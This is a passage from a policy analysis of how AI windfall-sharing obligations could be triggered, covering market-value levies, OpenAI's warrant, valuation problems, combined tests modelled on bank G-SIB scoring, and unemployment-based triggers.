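A firm without profit can pay in newly issued shares instead of cash. Suppose the invented firm, with 2 billion shares at $300 each, owes 2.5 percent of its value, or $15 billion. It issues about 51.3 million new shares to the recipient, who then holds 2.5 percent of the enlarged total. The business is still worth $600 billion, but with more shares, each is worth $292.50. An investor with 1,000 shares has lost $7,500, and the firm has as much money for research as before.

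Paying in cash would have cost that investor the same amount. The firm would have been worth $585 billion after paying out $15 billion, and each of its 2 billion shares would again have been worth $292.50. Paying in shares therefore solves the firm's shortage of cash, but it costs the owners just as much, and the recipients must wait for dividends or sell their shares to get cash.

With payments of 2.5 percent a year, an investor who neither buys nor sells keeps 78 percent of the original stake after ten years and half of it after about 27, whereas the Sanders bill takes half at once. The investor may still get richer. If the company's value grows by 8 percent a year, the value of the investor's holding grows by 5.3 percent a year.

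O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest giving a nonprofit contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares only if the firm earns windfall profits. The conversion could depend on market value instead. Either way, the nonprofit holds its claim from the start, so it does not have to ask the firm to issue shares after the firm has become very powerful.

### Two yearly levies

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2021), proposed an American Equity Fund in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Every company above an unspecified valuation would transfer shares worth 2.5 percent of its market value to the fund each year. Owners of private land would pay 2.5 percent of its value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive money and shares each year.

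Altman prefers market value to profit because companies can disguise their profits, defer them or move them offshore, and because a public that owns shares will want companies to do well. He starts with American companies worth about $50 trillion and private land worth about $30 trillion, and assumes that both double in a decade, to $160 trillion in total. A 15 percent fall in prices caused by the levies would reduce that to $136 trillion. Levies of 2.5 percent would then raise $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults, about $8,500 of it from companies. The calculation counts every American company, although only those above the threshold would pay.

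*A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock* (Saez and Zucman, 2021) proposes a much lighter levy. All listed companies based in the G20 countries, along with private ones worth more than about $1 billion, would pay 0.2 percent of their market value each year, in cash or shares. On $90 trillion of listed shares, the tax would raise about $180 billion a year. It has no threshold for listed companies, so their market value determines only how much they pay. Tax authorities would sell the shares they received, so no company would become public property, but each private stake would shrink a little every year.

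An annual tax of 0.2 percent would take 2 percent of a company from its existing owners in ten years and 18 percent in a century. Saez and Zucman also consider a 1 percent rate, which they say would take 73 percent in a century. The correct figure is 63 percent, because 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. Saez and Zucman point out that American mutual funds charged savers about 0.5 percent of their assets on average in 2018, more than twice the proposed tax.

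If governments did raise the rate to 1 percent, Saez and Zucman suggest that the levy could become a minimum tax, with a firm paying only the amount by which the levy exceeds its profit tax. The hypothetical firm worth $600 billion would face a minimum of $6 billion. It would owe another $1 billion if it had already paid $5 billion in profit tax, and the full $6 billion in the year it made no profit. This resembles Pakistan's turnover rule, but has the advantage that a retailer with thin margins and a modest market value would owe little.

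A levy can also apply to the increase in a company's market value instead of its total value. *A Modern Excess Profit Tax* (2022), a paper from the EU Tax Observatory, proposed a 33 percent tax on the gain in energy companies' market value between January and September 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised oil and gas prices. This design suits a sudden windfall whose cause has a clear date. The gains from AI have built up over years, so it would be much harder to agree on a starting date.

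### OpenAI's warrant and its earlier profit cap

OpenAI already has an obligation that depends on its share price. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, holds a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a set price. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the amount increases with the price. The Foundation also held 26 percent of the company after a reorganisation in October 2025. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) values that stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

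A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of 16.6 percent a year. If the price grows by 10 percent a year, which would please most investors, it roughly quadruples over that period and the warrant pays nothing.

OpenAI's description does not give the size of the warrant, but a hypothetical one shows how such instruments usually work. Suppose the share price starts at $100, the set price is $1,000 and the warrant covers 100 million shares. At a final price of $1,000, the warrant is worthless. At $1,250, the holder gains $250 per share, or $25 billion in total, which is equivalent to 20 million free shares. At $2,000, the gain is $100 billion, or 50 million free shares. The payout therefore rises gradually from zero once the share price passes the threshold, with no sudden jump.

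The warrant depends on the price of one share, which can behave differently from the value of the company. If a firm worth $500 billion sells $100 billion of new shares at the current price, it is then worth $600 billion, but its share price is unchanged. Only a trigger based on market value counts the money raised. Market value is therefore better for detecting a firm's command over resources, and share price is better for detecting a windfall to its owners.

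The warrant's main flaw is that only the share price at expiry in 2040 counts, so the company could be enormously valuable for a decade and owe nothing extra if its shares fell in the last year. The Foundation's ordinary shares make up for some of this.

Before its reorganisation, OpenAI limited what its investors could earn. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, first-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Today every shareholder owns ordinary stock with no limit on returns.

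The better arrangement for the nonprofit depends on the company's eventual value. Suppose, for illustration, that under the old cap all other holders together could take the first $1 trillion and the nonprofit received the rest. If the company were worth $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would get $200 billion under the cap and $312 billion from an undiluted 26 percent stake. If it were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion from the stake, and the warrant would have to supply another $6.4 trillion to match the cap. In this example, the stake is better up to a company value of about $1.35 trillion, and the cap is better above that. A cap therefore concentrates sharing in the extreme outcomes that the Windfall Clause addresses.

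A cap on investor returns also has problems as a trigger. It depends on each investor's return, so a small company with very lucky early investors reaches it before a giant company whose investors arrived late. It takes effect only after investors have collected their money, possibly later than an ordinary profit trigger would. O'Keefe and colleagues note that it would also create a class of shareholders who can never receive another dividend.

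### How a levy lowers the price it depends on

Investors will pay less for a company once they expect it to owe part of its value every year. The lower price reduces the levy and may take the company below the threshold. Revenue has no comparable feedback, since customers do not pay less for a product because its maker expects a tax.

The firm that distributes $40 billion a year is worth $1 trillion without a levy. A permanent levy of 2.5 percent a year on its whole value V leaves the existing owners $40 billion − 0.025V in the first year. Dividing that amount by 0.04 must give V, so V is $40 billion divided by 0.065, or about $615 billion. The first-year levy is then $15.4 billion. That is 38 percent of what the firm distributes, much more than the 2.5 percent rate suggests, because the rate applies to the firm's whole value rather than its annual distributions.

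Now suppose that a firm owes 2.5 percent of its whole value if it is worth more than $800 billion, and that this threshold grows as fast as the firm. If investors expect the firm to pay the levy, it is worth $615 billion, which is below the threshold, so it owes nothing. If they expect it not to pay, it is worth $1 trillion, so it owes the levy. Neither expectation can be right, so no steady price is consistent with the rule. The same is true of every firm that would be worth between $800 billion and $1.3 trillion without the levy. At Saez and Zucman's rate of 0.2 percent, the range would be only $800 billion to $840 billion.

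The firm's shares would still have a market price. That price might hover near $800 billion for the whole firm, above the threshold in some years and below it in others. Investors could reasonably pay $800 billion if they expected the levy to apply about 40 percent of the time. But a small piece of news could then determine whether the firm owed $20 billion or nothing, so managers would have a strong incentive to supply bad news shortly before the measurement date.

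Applying the levy only to value above the threshold avoids this problem. If the levy takes 2.5 percent of the value above $800 billion, then V = ($40 billion − 0.025 × (V − $800 billion))/0.04, which gives a market value of about $923 billion. This is above the threshold, so investors correctly expect the firm to pay.

| Rule | Value of the firm | Levy in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| No levy | $1,000 billion | None |
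| 2.5% of its whole value | $615 billion | $15.4 billion |
| 2.5% of its whole value, but only if it is worth more than $800 billion | No steady value | Uncertain |
| 2.5% of the value above $800 billion, with a threshold that grows with the firm | $923 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 2.5% of the value above $800 billion, with a fixed threshold | $806 billion | $0.1 billion |

The last row uses the earlier assumptions of 4 percent growth and an 8 percent required return. If the threshold stays fixed at $800 billion, the firm pays almost nothing at first but more and more as it outgrows the threshold, and investors subtract those later payments from today's price. A tax meant to apply only to exceptional size therefore needs a threshold that grows.

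These results cast doubt on Altman's assumption that a 2.5 percent levy would lower prices by 15 percent. With the 4 percent gap between the required return and growth, a levy on a company's whole value lowers it by 38 percent. For the fall to be only 15 percent, the gap would have to be about 14 percent, which means companies would distribute a seventh of their value every year. Taxing only the excess over a threshold would reduce the fall, and so would Altman's plan to phase the levy in as the economy grows. But Altman applies the levy to the whole value of companies when estimating the payments to citizens. With a 38 percent fall, the levy on companies would provide about $6,150 per adult rather than $8,500.

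Share prices fall as soon as investors believe the levy will be imposed. Saez and Zucman, who estimate a 5 percent fall for their own tax, observe that the people who own the shares on that day bear the cost. Anyone who buys later pays a lower price and earns a normal return.

### When prices jump

Share prices can move very far in a few days for reasons that have little to do with economic power. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 103 percent more than a year earlier. Reports of the market's reaction differ because they cover different hours. *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang* (Phillips, 2026) has the shares rising by 2.3 percent, which happened in trading after the exchange had closed on the 17th. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in an article on the doubling of Nvidia's revenue, has them falling. The financial newsletter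 writer Dark Nakano (2026), in *NVIDIA*, puts them almost 3 percent up before the opening on the 18th and 2.9 percent down, at $150.96, by that day's close. A scheme that uses closing prices would therefore record a fall.

On Friday 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell by 14 percent after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, was examining the company's accounts. Nvidia lost about $901 billion of market value that week, the largest one-week loss on record for any company (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*). The following Monday, the shares rose by 31 percent because Jensen Huang had returned as chief executive, a gain of about $1 trillion (Hong, 2026, *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*).

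By these figures, Nvidia was worth about $3.9 trillion at the start of that week, $3.0 trillion at the end and $4.0 trillion one trading day later. It would have been above a $3.5 trillion threshold, below it and above it again within about ten days, although its chips, customers and factories stayed the same. A warrant like OpenAI's, tested on a single day, could have paid nothing on the Friday and tens of billions of dollars on the Monday.

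The usual remedy is to average the closing value over a period, as the European Union does over a year in its test for large digital platforms. Monday's gain of $1 trillion would have moved a one-year average by only about $4 billion that day. Averaging also delays the trigger. If a firm's value jumps from $500 billion to $1.5 trillion and stays there, the average takes six months to reach $1 trillion, though that is still likely to be much sooner than a profit trigger would take effect. Averaging does not solve the feedback problem, because the average of a steady price is the same price.

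Setting the threshold as a share of the value of all listed companies removes the effect of market-wide swings. A fall in technology shares that autumn took the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, into a correction, a drop of at least a tenth from its peak (AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026)). But on 20 November the index fell by 3 percent and Nvidia by 14 percent. Most of Nvidia's loss that day was therefore specific to the company, so a scheme with a relative threshold would still need to average company values over time.

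A bubble is harder to deal with, because it can outlast any reasonable averaging period. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion pays 2.5 percent in cash, or $25 billion, and its shares then lose 81 percent, as Nvidia's did in the year after it disclosed an earlier SEC inquiry in 2002. The firm has paid 13 percent of its value after the crash. If it pays in shares instead, the recipients still hold 2.5 percent of the company after the crash, but their stake is worth only $4.75 billion. Paying in shares is fair to the firm, but the recipients would be unwise to spend the expected proceeds in advance.

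If a scheme is concerned with power, triggering the obligation during a bubble is less of a mistake than it seems. While its share price is high, the firm can use its shares to buy real resources, and it keeps them after the crash.

### Firms without a share price

Several of the most important AI companies have been unlisted for years. An unlisted company's latest valuation may be a year out of date, and it tends to be too high because new investors often receive preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before other shareholders do. If investors pay $10 billion for a tenth of a company on those terms, its headline valuation is $100 billion. But if someone later buys the company for $30 billion, the investors can take back their $10 billion instead of a tenth of the price. Ordinary shares lack this protection and are worth less, so the headline valuation overstates the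 company's value.

A company near a threshold could avoid crossing it by accepting a lower headline price in return for better terms. It could also borrow through convertible notes, which postpone setting a price.

Saez and Zucman would value private firms by comparison with listed ones, as bankers do. Suppose a private rival of Anthropic has revenue of $40 billion a year. At its highest price on 19 November, Anthropic was worth about 29 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. By 2:20 that afternoon, the shares were around $95 and the ratio was 24. The rival's estimated value would have fallen from roughly $1.18 trillion to $970 billion, crossing a $1 trillion threshold. A drafter could reduce such swings by averaging over several comparable firms and many months, but few companies are comparable to a leading AI laboratory. An AI division inside a larger company is no easier to value,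 because the share price also reflects the company's other businesses, such as advertising or software.

If a firm pays in shares, errors in valuing its tax base don't change how many shares it owes. A firm that owes 0.2 percent of its shares owes the same number whether it is worth $500 billion or $900 billion. Saez and Zucman add that when the tax authority sells the shares, it creates a market that didn't exist before. For a private firm with a single owner and little cash, they would let the government record a notional stake that grows by 0.2 percent a year and collect it when the owner sells the business or lists it. But determining whether a firm has reached a threshold in the first place still requires a valuation.

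Altman avoids the difficulty by using a revenue threshold for private companies. Those with revenue above $1 billion a year would build up their obligation in shares for a limited number of years until they went public, and would pay cash if they stayed private too long. This mixture is sensible because revenue is the one figure an unlisted firm cannot easily dispute. A contract might also let the recipient buy a small block of shares at the firm's declared valuation, which would make it expensive to declare too low a value.

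### Debt and leaving the exchange

Market value counts only the shareholders' stake in a firm, so the firm can lower it by borrowing to buy back shares. If a company worth $1 trillion with no debt borrows $300 billion to do this, its market value falls to about $700 billion, but its models, staff and data centres are unchanged and its shareholders have lost nothing. American tax law already encourages borrowing by letting companies deduct interest from their taxable profit. Saez and Zucman reply that governments could tax corporate bonds at the same rate as shares.

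Adding the firm's debt to its market value is simpler for a trigger, and it brings the company in the example back to $1 trillion. Financial analysts usually subtract cash as well. That would suit a scheme concerned with the owners' windfall, since borrowing money and leaving it in the bank makes nobody richer. But a scheme concerned with power should count the cash, because $300 billion in the bank lets a firm do a great deal.

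If the obligation applied only to listed companies, some would stay private to avoid it. By the price formula, escaping Saez and Zucman's levy would be worth about $48 billion to the owners of the $1 trillion firm. That may not be enough for them to give up the stock exchange, where Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November. But escaping a 2.5 percent levy on the whole firm would be worth $385 billion, so a heavy levy has to cover unlisted companies as well, even though they are hard to value.

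Listing in another country is easier to deal with. Saez and Zucman would charge a company listed in a tax haven in proportion to its sales in the G20, so a company with 80 percent of its sales in the G20 would pay 0.16 percent of its value instead of 0.2 percent. A single country could do the same. If Japan had no such tax and Toyota made a fifth of its sales in Germany, Germany could charge Toyota 0.04 percent of its worldwide value. Altman suggests a similar test based on the share of a company's revenue earned in America. A voluntary contract needs no such rule because it binds the company that signed it wherever its shares trade, even if they don't trade at all.

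## Combined tests, indices of influence and outside conditions

A test based on profit, revenue or market value alone misses some firms that the others would catch, so a drafter may want to use several measures. Depending on how the rule combines them, this can identify powerful firms more reliably or give firms more ways to escape the obligation.

### Four ways to combine measures

Under an "and" test, a firm owes something only if every figure passes its threshold, while under an "or" test one figure is enough. A weighted score multiplies each figure by a weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a single threshold. With designation, an authority looks at the evidence and decides whether the firm owes anything.

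The invented firm from earlier shows the difference. It has revenue of $100 billion and a market value of $600 billion in both years, but its profit falls from $30 billion to zero when it spends more on research. Suppose the thresholds are $80 billion of revenue, $20 billion of profit and $500 billion of market value. The score is a weighted average of the three figures, each divided by its threshold, and the firm owes something if the score is above 1.

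| Rule | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| "And" test | Owes | Owes nothing, because profit is too low |
| "Or" test | Owes | Owes |
| Score with equal weights | Owes (1.32) | Owes nothing (0.82) |
| Score with 10% on profit and 45% on each of the others | Owes (1.25) | Owes (1.10) |
| Designation | Almost certainly owes | Depends on what the authority makes of the research spending |

A firm can escape an "and" test by lowering only one figure, and it will choose the easiest, which is usually profit. It has to lower all of them to escape an "or" test. However, an "or" test also wrongly picks out more ordinary firms. Suppose each of the three measures misses a powerful firm one time in five and wrongly picks out one ordinary firm in 20, and that these errors are unrelated. An "and" test would then miss 49 percent of powerful firms and pick out almost no ordinary ones. An "or" test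 would miss less than 1 percent of powerful firms but pick out about one ordinary firm in seven. The contrast is smaller in practice because real errors tend to coincide.

### Laws that join several tests

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that restricts how the largest online platforms treat their users and competitors, uses both kinds of test. The European Commission presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it is large and has many users. It is large if it had at least €7.5 billion of turnover in the EU in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. It must also provide the same service in at least three member states. The service must have had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and at least 10,000 yearly business users there in each of the last three years.

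ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, met the test only because of the "or". Its European turnover was too low, but its market value was far above €75 billion. ByteDance objected that most of this value came from its business in China. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in 2024, reasoning that a high worldwide value, together with TikTok's many European users, reflected the company's ability to make money from those users.

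The Commission can decline to designate a service that passes the thresholds, or designate one that does not. Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser passed the thresholds, but the companies persuaded the Commission that these services were not important gateways to customers. The Commission designated Apple's tablet operating system although it had too few users to pass.

A similar test would work for a company with a popular chatbot, although the three-year requirement would delay its effect. The test would miss a laboratory that sold its models mainly to businesses and armed forces, even if they relied on it heavily.

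Britain relies more on judgement. Under a 2024 law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The company's turnover must exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain, but this threshold serves only to reassure smaller firms that the law does not concern them. The CMA must then find that the company has substantial and entrenched market power in the activity, looking at least five years ahead. It must also find that the company has a position of strategic significance, for instance because many other businesses depend on it. The CMA took about nine months to reach these conclusions about Google's search engine, in October 2025. The Commission took about two months after receiving companies' figures to name its first six gatekeepers, which had 22 services between them.

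Amount A, the OECD's plan to replace digital services taxes, combines a revenue test with a profit-margin test. It would cover multinational groups with revenue above €20 billion and pre-tax profit above 10 percent of revenue, with exceptions for industries such as mining and banking. The countries where a group's customers live would gain the right to tax a quarter of its profit above that 10 percent. A group with €100 billion of revenue and €30 billion of profit has €20 billion of profit above the 10 percent margin, so those countries could tax €5 billion.

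This "and" test exempts supermarkets, whose margins are thin, and small firms with high margins. It also exempts an AI company that spends all its income on research. The margin threshold is a kink, because only profit above 10 percent of revenue counts. The revenue threshold is a notch, because crossing it makes the amount subject to reallocation jump. For a group with a 30 percent margin, that amount goes from zero to about €1 billion as soon as revenue passes €20 billion.

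Amount A was still not in force in 2026. The OECD published a treaty text in October 2023, and governments missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it. At least 30 countries must ratify it, including the home countries of a large share of the affected groups, so it can hardly take effect without the United States. President Trump declared in January 2025 that the OECD's tax deal had no force there.

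### How regulators score banks

The closest working model for an index of influence comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted the banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold more capital, which means funding more of their business with shareholders' money and less with borrowing. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and banking supervisors, therefore needed to rank banks by importance. Its *Global systemically important banks* sets out a method that measures how much harm a bank's failure would cause and deliberately ignores how likely that failure is.

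The score has five categories, each with a weight of 20 percent.

| Category | Indicators and their weights |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on other countries (10%); liabilities to them (10%) |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system (6.67%); liabilities within it (6.67%); securities issued (6.67%) |
| Substitutability: how hard the bank would be to replace | Assets held in custody for clients (6.67%); payments handled (6.67%); new securities underwritten (3.33%); trading volume (3.33%) |
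| Complexity | Face value of privately traded derivatives (6.67%); assets with no observable market price (6.67%); securities held for trading or sale (6.67%) |

For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of banks that includes the 75 largest in the world. The overall score is

S = 10,000 × Σ wᵢ(xᵢ/Xᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of an indicator, xᵢ the bank's amount and Xᵢ the total for the sample. A bank with 3 percent of the total on every indicator scores 300.

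The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* requires banks that score 130 or more to hold extra capital, with the amount set by 100-point buckets. The surcharge is 1 percent of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for risk) for scores from 130 to 229, then 1.5, 2 and 2.5 percent in the next three buckets, and 3.5 percent from 530. A bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets must therefore hold another €2.5 billion of capital if its score rises from 229 to 230. The bank keeps this money, so the surcharge burdens it much less than an obligation to give the same sum away would.

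Because the score measures shares of a total, it needs no adjustment for inflation or growth. Total exposures in the sample rose from €66 trillion in 2013 to €112 trillion in 2024, and a bank that grew at the same pace kept the same score for size. But the score also cannot show when the whole industry becomes more dangerous. If every AI company doubled its influence over governments, none would score higher. American regulators avoid this with a second score that multiplies most of a bank's figures by fixed numbers instead of dividing them by world totals, and the bank must meet the larger of the two resulting surcharges.

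In 2013 the Basel Committee found that the weight on substitutability was raising the scores of banks that dominate payments and custody more than it had intended, so it capped that category at 500 points before averaging. As a result, a bank that handled every payment in the world and did nothing else would get at most 100 points, too few for any surcharge. Supervisors can use their judgement to add such a bank, but the rules reserve this for exceptional cases.

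### How banks shrink for one day

Banks report most of these figures as of the end of the year, so a bank near a threshold can lower its surcharge by shrinking briefly in December. Suppose a bank scores 235 and holds derivatives with a face value of €50 trillion. If it closes out €10 trillion of them before 31 December, its score falls by about 9 points to 226. The derivatives indicator has a weight of only 6.67 percent, but this drop is enough to move the bank to a lower bucket, and the bank can rebuild the positions in January.

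A fall in activity every December does not prove banks are manipulating their scores, because clients trade less over the holidays and other rules and levies also use year-end figures. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, separated these causes with data on 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks whose scores were close to a threshold, which had the most to gain, with banks further away. The two groups behaved much alike before the surcharge took effect in 2016. Afterwards, the banks near a threshold cut their derivatives significantly more at year-end.

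Naylor and colleagues attribute a yearly reduction of about €30 trillion in privately traded derivatives to the scoring system. This is roughly 5 percent of the world total and about half of the year-end fall. *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), a short version of the study, gives a range of 3 to 5 percent. Weaker evidence suggests that the system also reduces repos, which are short-term loans secured by securities.

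The manipulation changes which banks face surcharges. Naylor and colleagues cite a study by Garcia, Lewrick and Secnik that compared European banks' year-end scores with their scores at neighbouring quarter-ends. It estimated that between 2014 and 2020, up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements than they otherwise would have had, and three escaped the list altogether. Because scores are relative, an honest bank's score rises when its competitors shrink. This hurts retail banks, which cannot reduce their household loans for a week, whereas investment banks can easily cancel trades.

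The Basel Committee called the practice "unacceptable" in 2018. In 2024 it proposed that banks report averages over the whole year, preferably of daily values, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”*. Some evidence already suggests that averaging works. Under a different rule, which limits a bank's total borrowing, European banks could use their quarter-end positions, while some other countries required daily averages. The European banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks in those countries.

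The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), proposed in March 2026, would use averages for several indicators, soften the jumps between surcharge levels, and adjust the fixed numbers in the second score every year for growth and inflation. All three changes would suit a windfall-sharing scheme. A drafter who adopts a score should include them from the start, because banking regulators were still working on them a decade after the surcharge took effect.

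### An index for AI firms

Senator Sanders's bill describes the activity it would tax as "systemically important", a term also used in banking rules, but bases the test on revenue alone. An index of an AI firm's influence might instead combine its shares of all users of AI services, the world's AI computing power, government spending on AI, and lobbying on AI.

Two invented firms show how such an index would work. Alder runs a popular chatbot and lobbies heavily. Birch has few individual users but controls a lot of computing power and supplies governments.

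| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 30% | 3% |
| Share of computing power | 10% | 25% |
| Share of government spending on AI | 2% | 20% |
| Share of lobbying | 14% | 4% |
| Score with equal weights | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| Score with 10% each on users and lobbying, 40% each on the others | 920 | 1,870 |

With a threshold of 1,350, only Alder owes anything under equal weights, and only Birch does under the other set. The ranking is also very sensitive to small changes in the weights. If users and lobbying share one part of the weight equally, and computing and government spending share the rest, Alder is ahead when the first pair has 50 percent of the weight and behind when it has 47 percent. Nobody could show from evidence which figure is right.

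Equal weights make some kinds of influence much cheaper to reduce than others. Each percentage point on any indicator adds 25 points to the score. Washington's lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, so one percentage point of that total costs about $1.3 million, whereas a percentage point of the world's AI computing power costs billions. Alder could lower its score to about 1,250 by cutting its share of lobbying from 14 to 8 percent. It would save nearly $8 million a year in lobbying fees and avoid the whole obligation.

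A real cut in Alder's lobbying would be a benefit of the scheme. The Basel surcharge has a similar aim, since it gives banks a reason to avoid becoming more systemically important. But Alder could pay trade associations to lobby instead, and the index would then fall even though Alder's influence had not.

The other indicators are also open to dispute. A laboratory may rent its computing power from a cloud company, and both firms could plausibly say that the other controls it. Electricity use is easier to verify because utilities already meter it. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, according to Thomson Reuters. But electricity use understates the computing power of firms with the most efficient chips. Government spending on a firm is a poor measure of how much the government depends on it, because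 a firm that gives an agency free software may be just as hard to replace as one that charges for it. The time an agency would need to switch suppliers would be a better indicator, but somebody would have to estimate it.

A drafter can avoid the weights by using an "or" test. If a firm owes something whenever it has more than a fifth of the total on any of the first three indicators, Alder qualifies through its users and Birch through its computing power. This test still needs a defensible threshold for each indicator, but a firm cannot offset a high figure on one by lowering another.

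### Disputes, discretion and capture

An index or a designating authority can detect kinds of power that don't appear in company accounts, but it also gives firms more to dispute and lets them try to influence the people who decide. The American experience with large financial companies other than banks is discouraging. After 2010 a council of regulators designated four of them as systemically important, which brought stricter supervision. GE Capital ended its designation in 2016 by selling most of its business. The insurer MetLife sued, and a judge cancelled its designation, also in 2016, partly because the council had not considered what it would cost the company. The council removed the designations of AIG and Prudential under the next administration, leaving no company designated by the end of 2018.

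GE Capital's exit from designation was a success because the company had become less important. The other cases show that a designation may not survive a lawsuit or a change of government. A windfall-sharing obligation would give firms far more reason to fight designation, since they would lose money rather than just face closer supervision.

Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, is harder to detect. In January 2025, a week after the CMA opened its first investigation under the new law, the British government replaced the CMA's chairman with a former head of Amazon's British business, as part of a drive for economic growth. The appointment did not stop the CMA from designating Google that October and Apple soon afterwards. But an index of influence is meant to identify firms that can influence such appointments, and the most influential of them would have the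 best chance of avoiding identification.

Under the Basel rules, a home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower a bank's requirement than to raise it. A foreign authority that wants to raise the requirement also needs a stronger case than the home supervisor would. The stated reason is that the rules are minimum standards, but this should also make it harder for supervisors to favour their own country's banks. The Basel Committee publishes every indicator and total, so outsiders can recalculate the scores, and it reviews the method every three years. A windfall-sharing contract could copy these rules and also delay any change of weights until several years after the change is adopted, so that it is harder to predict at adoption which firms will benefit.

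An index is hardly worth this trouble for raising money, because the number of users and lobbyists a firm has is a poor guide to what it can pay. If the aim is to limit power, the better coverage may justify a small index with published data and fixed weights. Designation would then supplement the index in rare cases, as it does for banks.

### Unemployment as a trigger

A scheme can also tie the obligation to conditions in the wider economy. If its purpose is to help people who lose their work to AI, the obligation could start when unemployment is high. A single firm can do little to change the national unemployment rate, so this trigger avoids most of the manipulation that affects measures of a firm. But the rate can only determine when firms pay, so the scheme still needs a rule for which firms pay.

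Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in August. It would tax large AI companies to fund jobs in areas such as housing and child care. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, explains that when unemployment is 5 percent or less, a company would pay the larger of 2 percent of the value of its tokens and 3 percent of its AI revenue. Both rates rise with unemployment. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill uses a measure of unemployment called U-4, which counts the unemployed plus people who have given up looking because they believe there are no jobs for them.

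The token calculation gives the larger tax when a company's tokens are worth more than 1.5 times its AI revenue. This would happen to a company that gives AI away or uses it in its own products. If it sells $10 billion of AI services and processes tokens worth $20 billion at market prices, it pays $400 million instead of $300 million. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the company using the model would pay if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). That purpose would be hard to prove if the company simply stopped hiring.

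In this bill, unemployment affects only the tax rate, since companies would owe the tax even at full employment. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues in the same announcement that the tax will raise little if AI does not replace jobs. That is true only if AI sales are also weak. At the lowest rate, Anthropic alone would owe about $510 million on its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, if all of it were taxable. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models.

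The unemployment rate counts people out of work whatever the reason, so a recession not caused by AI would also raise the tax. American unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April 2020 because of the pandemic. The bill would let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which would bring back official discretion.

Other American proposals use unemployment to trigger public help rather than a tax. Senator Brian Schatz planned a bill with an automatic government response once unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two consecutive quarters (Kumaresan, *AI Tax Coming?*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden's bill would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026). These schemes need money once their condition is met, and a windfall-sharing obligation could use the same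 condition to supply it.

Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, proposes a true trigger. Companies would owe nothing until a "Job Disruption Index" had stayed above 37 for six months, and the tax would stop if the index fell to a lower level, such as 33. The gap prevents the tax from switching on and off repeatedly. The index is

JDI = (100 − E) + (U6 − U3) + 2(C − W)(E/100),

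where E is the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, U3 is the usual unemployment rate, U6 is a broader rate that includes people who want full-time work but can find only part-time work, C is inflation and W is wage growth. Mills puts its normal level at 22 and estimates that it peaked at 35 after the 2008 financial crisis.

Each quarter, companies would pay shares or cash worth 0.01 percent of their market value for every point by which the index exceeds 22. At an index of 37, the rate would be 0.15 percent, or $900 million for the hypothetical $600 billion firm. The rate could reach at most 0.49 percent. Mills would tax all companies, because AI itself may become cheap and the firms that use it may gain most, much as Amazon and Google gained more from the internet than the companies that sold bandwidth.

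The index has a serious flaw, because rising wages for people who still have jobs cancel out other people's job losses. Suppose the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job falls from 80 to 65 percent, the gap between U6 and U3 widens to 5 points, and wages grow 5 points faster than prices. The index is 35 + 5 − 6.5, or 33.5, so the tax never starts, although far more people are out of work than after 2008. This could easily happen if AI made the remaining workers more productive and goods cheaper. If employment stayed normal but prices rose 9 points faster than wages for six months, perhaps because of a war, the index would pass 37. A drafter could fix both problems by removing the wage term and giving falling wages a separate threshold.

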